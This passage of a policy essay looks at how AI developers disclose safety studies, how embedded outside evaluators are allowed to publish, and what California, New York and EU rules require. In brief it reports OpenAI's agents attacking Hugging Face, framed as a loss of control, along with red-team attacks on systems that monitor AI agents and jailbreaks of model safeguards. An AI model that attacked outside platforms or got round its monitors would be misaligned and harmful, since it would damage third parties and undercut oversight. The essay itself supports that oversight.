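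Hazards often fade once someone fixes the vulnerability, but a trade secret can remain valuable for years, and the company is the main judge of what counts as one. Nobody can tell after the fact whether the company would have cut the same passage from a favourable report, which is another reason to agree in advance on the categories of material it may withhold.

Tiered reporting is meant to solve both problems by giving different readers different versions of a report. Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, are an example. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that its evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its February 2026 report. They also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

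METR (2026), which had seen the private passages, judged in May that this section of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the wording and level of detail of its questions, and its reliance on answers that earlier METR research suggested would be poorly calibrated. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Readers learned of this assessment without seeing the private passages themselves.

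This arrangement works only if readers trust the intermediaries. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects developers' secrets with six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to restricted within METR itself. Such precautions give companies a reason to share more, but they also prevent readers from checking some of the evidence. If two evaluators disagreed about a hidden passage, an outsider couldn't tell who was right.

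Tiered disclosure also doesn't require anyone to act on the findings. OpenAI will let the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board see Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee is an independent oversight body within OpenAI's structure, so this access helps if executives have hidden bad news from the board, but not if the committee itself decides that the public needn't know.

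Technical tools can remove some of the conflict. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, administers one of its safety tests privately and keeps prompts in reserve. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes an accompanying post by Google DeepMind researchers, which says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This kind of arrangement hides the questions from the developer, so it could be useful for biology or hacking tests, but someone still has to decide whether to publish the score.

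### The negotiations of October 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

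Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies worried that people working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. One source said the companies had discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

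Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses. The clause's effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the term covers everything an evaluator learns at the company, the company can effectively veto the report.

Anthropic answered that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, criteria, conclusions and publication decisions. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

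These answers do not fully deny the sources' account. Anthropic's answer leaves open that the description may have fit some of its discussions, and its answer about new firms confirms that it wanted approval rights over them. OpenAI could still remove the evidence that makes a conclusion convincing, even without a right to approve the full text. The sources also described negotiating positions, which often change, so the final terms are better evidence of what the companies were willing to accept.

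### The terms they agreed

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, two days after the Reuters story. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models were off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

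Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fixed the categories of permitted redactions in advance. It also reports that METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This partly addresses the worry about leaks without giving Anthropic control over the report.

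Newer evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would see less than METR but could publish without approval. It says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

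Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship with the company. A trial period may prevent honest mistakes. But if evaluators get better access only after a first report that the company has to approve, they have a reason to write one the company will like. Anthropic could also deal with mistakes by letting new evaluators publish and publishing its own reply alongside, so that readers could judge who was right.

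OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover disputes, statements by employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. The four assessments differ greatly.

| Arrangement | Subject | Control over publication | What readers may not see |
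|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own system card | Tests the developer chooses to report | The developer decides | Any study it leaves out |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR decides, with no company veto | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Anything Anthropic does not approve |
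| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo publishes two reports | Confidential evidence and some statements by employees |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish findings, on unclear terms | Unclear, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope | Confidential information, under OpenAI's usual practice |
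| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

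The rule against hiding bad news is a good one, but it may be difficult to enforce because a company can nearly always give another reason. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo itself because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar promise not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. If a damaging set of training records were also commercially sensitive, OpenAI could truthfully cite the commercial sensitivity, and Apollo would have trouble showing that the damaging content had influenced the decision.

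Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a statement and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers, who wouldn't usually learn of such a refusal.

Employees have to speak to the evaluators first, though, and OpenAI selects which of them Apollo may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She also complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it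 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's complaint applies directly to withheld studies. A researcher whose alarming experiment never appeared in a report might mention it to a colleague on Slack, but it wouldn't necessarily appear in the documents OpenAI prepared for an assessor. An evaluator could therefore miss the experiment even if it were free to publish everything it found.

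OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four evaluators good choices, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

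Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has one feature that other evaluators could copy. Transluce will publicly report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or go directly to the committee. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities. None of these terms requires OpenAI to grant the access Transluce requests.

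### Why evaluators hold back

Even an evaluator with full control of its report may soften it, because it needs the company's cooperation next time. METR says its dependence on good relationships with companies affected its risk report. It offered participants a "silent exit" and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. If a company can leave without readers finding out, readers can't tell whether it never took part or left because it disliked the findings.

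METR faced the same pressure when it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated OpenAI's agents after they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted the report and handled redactions.

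METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since most organisations don't describe how their clients influenced them. Its admissions also show why a contract that guarantees editorial control can't guarantee a frank report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Evaluators could resist this pressure better if they all insisted on the same conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Transluce will describe the conditions of its work using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. If every respected evaluator refused to work without such conditions, a developer couldn't hire a more obliging one. At present it can, and it may also choose a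 firm the public has never heard of.

### An evaluator's right and a company's duty

These agreements all concern what evaluators may publish about their own assessments. They don't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to publish the studies their employees run. Readers could easily assume that an announcement that a company has "given up its veto" covers both.

Suppose a developer starts 50 safety studies in a year. An embedded evaluator carries out three assessments of its own and examines ten of the developer's studies. The evaluator's right to publish covers its three assessments and anything it wants to say about those ten studies. The other 40 studies stay private unless the developer releases them.

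OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about safety or to provide additional evidence for them. An assessor who starts with those claims may find that one is false, but a study that the company dropped because of its result may have produced no claim to check.

Developers can also make an evaluator's right worthless by leaving too little time to use it. The UK AI Security Institute found a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. That may be true, but readers had to take the company's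 word for it. If OpenAI had been required to publish the full results, readers could at least have examined them.

METR might be able to narrow this gap at Anthropic. Because it can publish findings about the company's practices, it could report how many safety studies Anthropic began, finished and published in a given period. Outsiders could then calculate what share of its studies the company withholds, and the numbers would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers. METR would need complete records of test runs to count the studies, and nothing suggests that it has agreed to count them. Transluce couldn't do the same at OpenAI because it will see only a selection of the company's evaluations.

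METR's published work gives some grounds for optimism about evaluators, though not about internal studies. METR's website lists three-week exercises in which researchers attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents in March and OpenAI's in October, and found new vulnerabilities in both. The companies might have preferred to keep such findings to themselves, but both let outsiders look for them and publish at least a summary.

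### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train the models requiring the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing the risk assessments they conducted under the framework and the results. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of risks from models they use internally.

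New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a tougher version in 2025, but amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows larger fines for repeated violations.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it promise to follow detailed rules that help them comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, they write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report is more detailed than California's public summary. It includes evaluation results and random samples of what the model was asked and how it responded, so officials can judge a test for themselves.

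| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in advance | General framework, no plan for each study | General framework, no plan for each study | General framework with risk levels set in advance, no public plan for each study |
| Results | Summaries | Summaries | Detailed report, but not every study |
| Readers | The public for released models, state officials for internal use | The public, with some filings to state officials | The AI Office, with public summaries where needed to deal with risks |
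| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three requires companies to preregister safety studies or to publish every one they run. SB 53 covers assessments that a developer carries out under its framework, so a team could describe an awkward experiment as ordinary research and leave it out of the report. A regulator could object if the experiment obviously concerned a catastrophic risk, but would first have to know that the experiment existed.

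SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes much of what developers' safety studies cover. It is limited to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. A drop in a chatbot's score on self-harm conversations wouldn't normally qualify, nor would a study showing that a chatbot makes people lonely or an economist's forecast of job losses. The selective reporting that former employees have complained about could therefore continue without breaking this law.

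The law handles redactions better than most voluntary promises do. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer therefore can't cut a passage from a required document without saying so, and investigators can later check what it removed. But these rules don't cover studies that were never included in a required document.

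SB 53 also allows the state to fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If a developer chose to promise in its framework that it would register every dangerous-capability evaluation before running it and publish the results within six months, breaking that promise would violate state law.

The same feature gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a developer promises only to "conduct appropriate evaluations", it is hard to show that it broke the promise. Legislators or customers who want precise promises may have to require them, because a company that volunteers one takes on a legal risk that its rivals don't.

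The fines in California and New York are small for companies of this size. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets SB 53's revenue threshold, and much less for a company like OpenAI. The EU's maximum would be €300 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion. But large fines have an effect only if they are imposed, and medicine's experience with missing trial results is discouraging.

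State prosecutors have shown some willingness to go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Incidents like that one have victims who notice them, but outsiders rarely learn of a dropped study. The people most likely to know about one are the employees who worked on it, so SB 53's whistleblower protections could do more than its fines to expose withheld results.

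Two other California bills from 2025 concern the people who check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that private organisations certify developers under state supervision, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. Certification could be a strong incentive to register studies if the certifying body required it, because developers that refused would lose that legal protection. It could also weaken the pressure to be open if developers could choose the least demanding body. As introduced, neither bill required developers to publish all their internal studies.

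The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, is much weaker than any of these laws. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't explain how the reviews should work. President Trump has called it "morally binding". OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded assessments, so it may have had some effect. A company that abandoned such assessments would face embarrassment but probably no other penalty.

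### What journals, funders and auditors could ask for

AI journals and conferences could follow medical editors and refuse to publish unregistered safety studies, including those submitted by company researchers. Many of these researchers care about publishing in leading venues, so their employers would have some reason to comply. Editors could also ask companies to disclose related studies that they had started but not published.

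Developers publish system cards and risk reports on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. If conferences made their rules strict, a company could publish a study as a blog post instead of a conference paper, and journalists and policymakers would probably still read it. A rule strict enough to be useful might therefore reduce the number of company studies that get any peer review.

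Funders also have little leverage over the largest developers, which pay for their own research. They have more over outside evaluators. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors on that scale could require an evaluator to register its plans, disclose the terms it accepted from developers and publish by a fixed date. The evaluator could then tell a developer that it wasn't free to accept a veto over publication, which is easier than refusing one on its own. Funders of uplift studies, some of which are paid for partly by industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, could ask for the same things.

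Auditors have the best chance of seeing a company's unpublished studies. AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI developers, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. MINT Research reports that AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. According to the framework, credible audits depend on deep access to a company.

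Evaluators usually test how a model behaves, but an auditor could also check whether a company's account of its research is complete. It could sample the company's internal safety studies and check whether each had a registered plan and published results. If the company had started 50 studies and withheld ten, a random sample of ten would have about a 92% chance of including at least one withheld study. Without publishing the studies themselves, the auditor could report that, for example, two of the ten it sampled were missing from the public record, and the company would then have to explain why.

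An audit works only if the auditor draws its sample from a full list of studies. If the company prepares the list, it can leave out the studies it wants to hide, and the auditor will find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to compare the list with records the company has less reason to alter, such as computing logs, ethics applications and messages between employees. METR's access at Anthropic might extend to some of these records, but the assessors at OpenAI would have to request them.

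Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI can choose and dismiss their evaluators, at least when a contract ends. An auditor in that position can still refuse to sign a favourable opinion. It could announce in advance that it will give no weight to a safety study without a registered plan, or to one from a company that won't say how many studies it has left unpublished. A developer could reject those conditions and still publish its system card, but without a signed opinion from the auditor.
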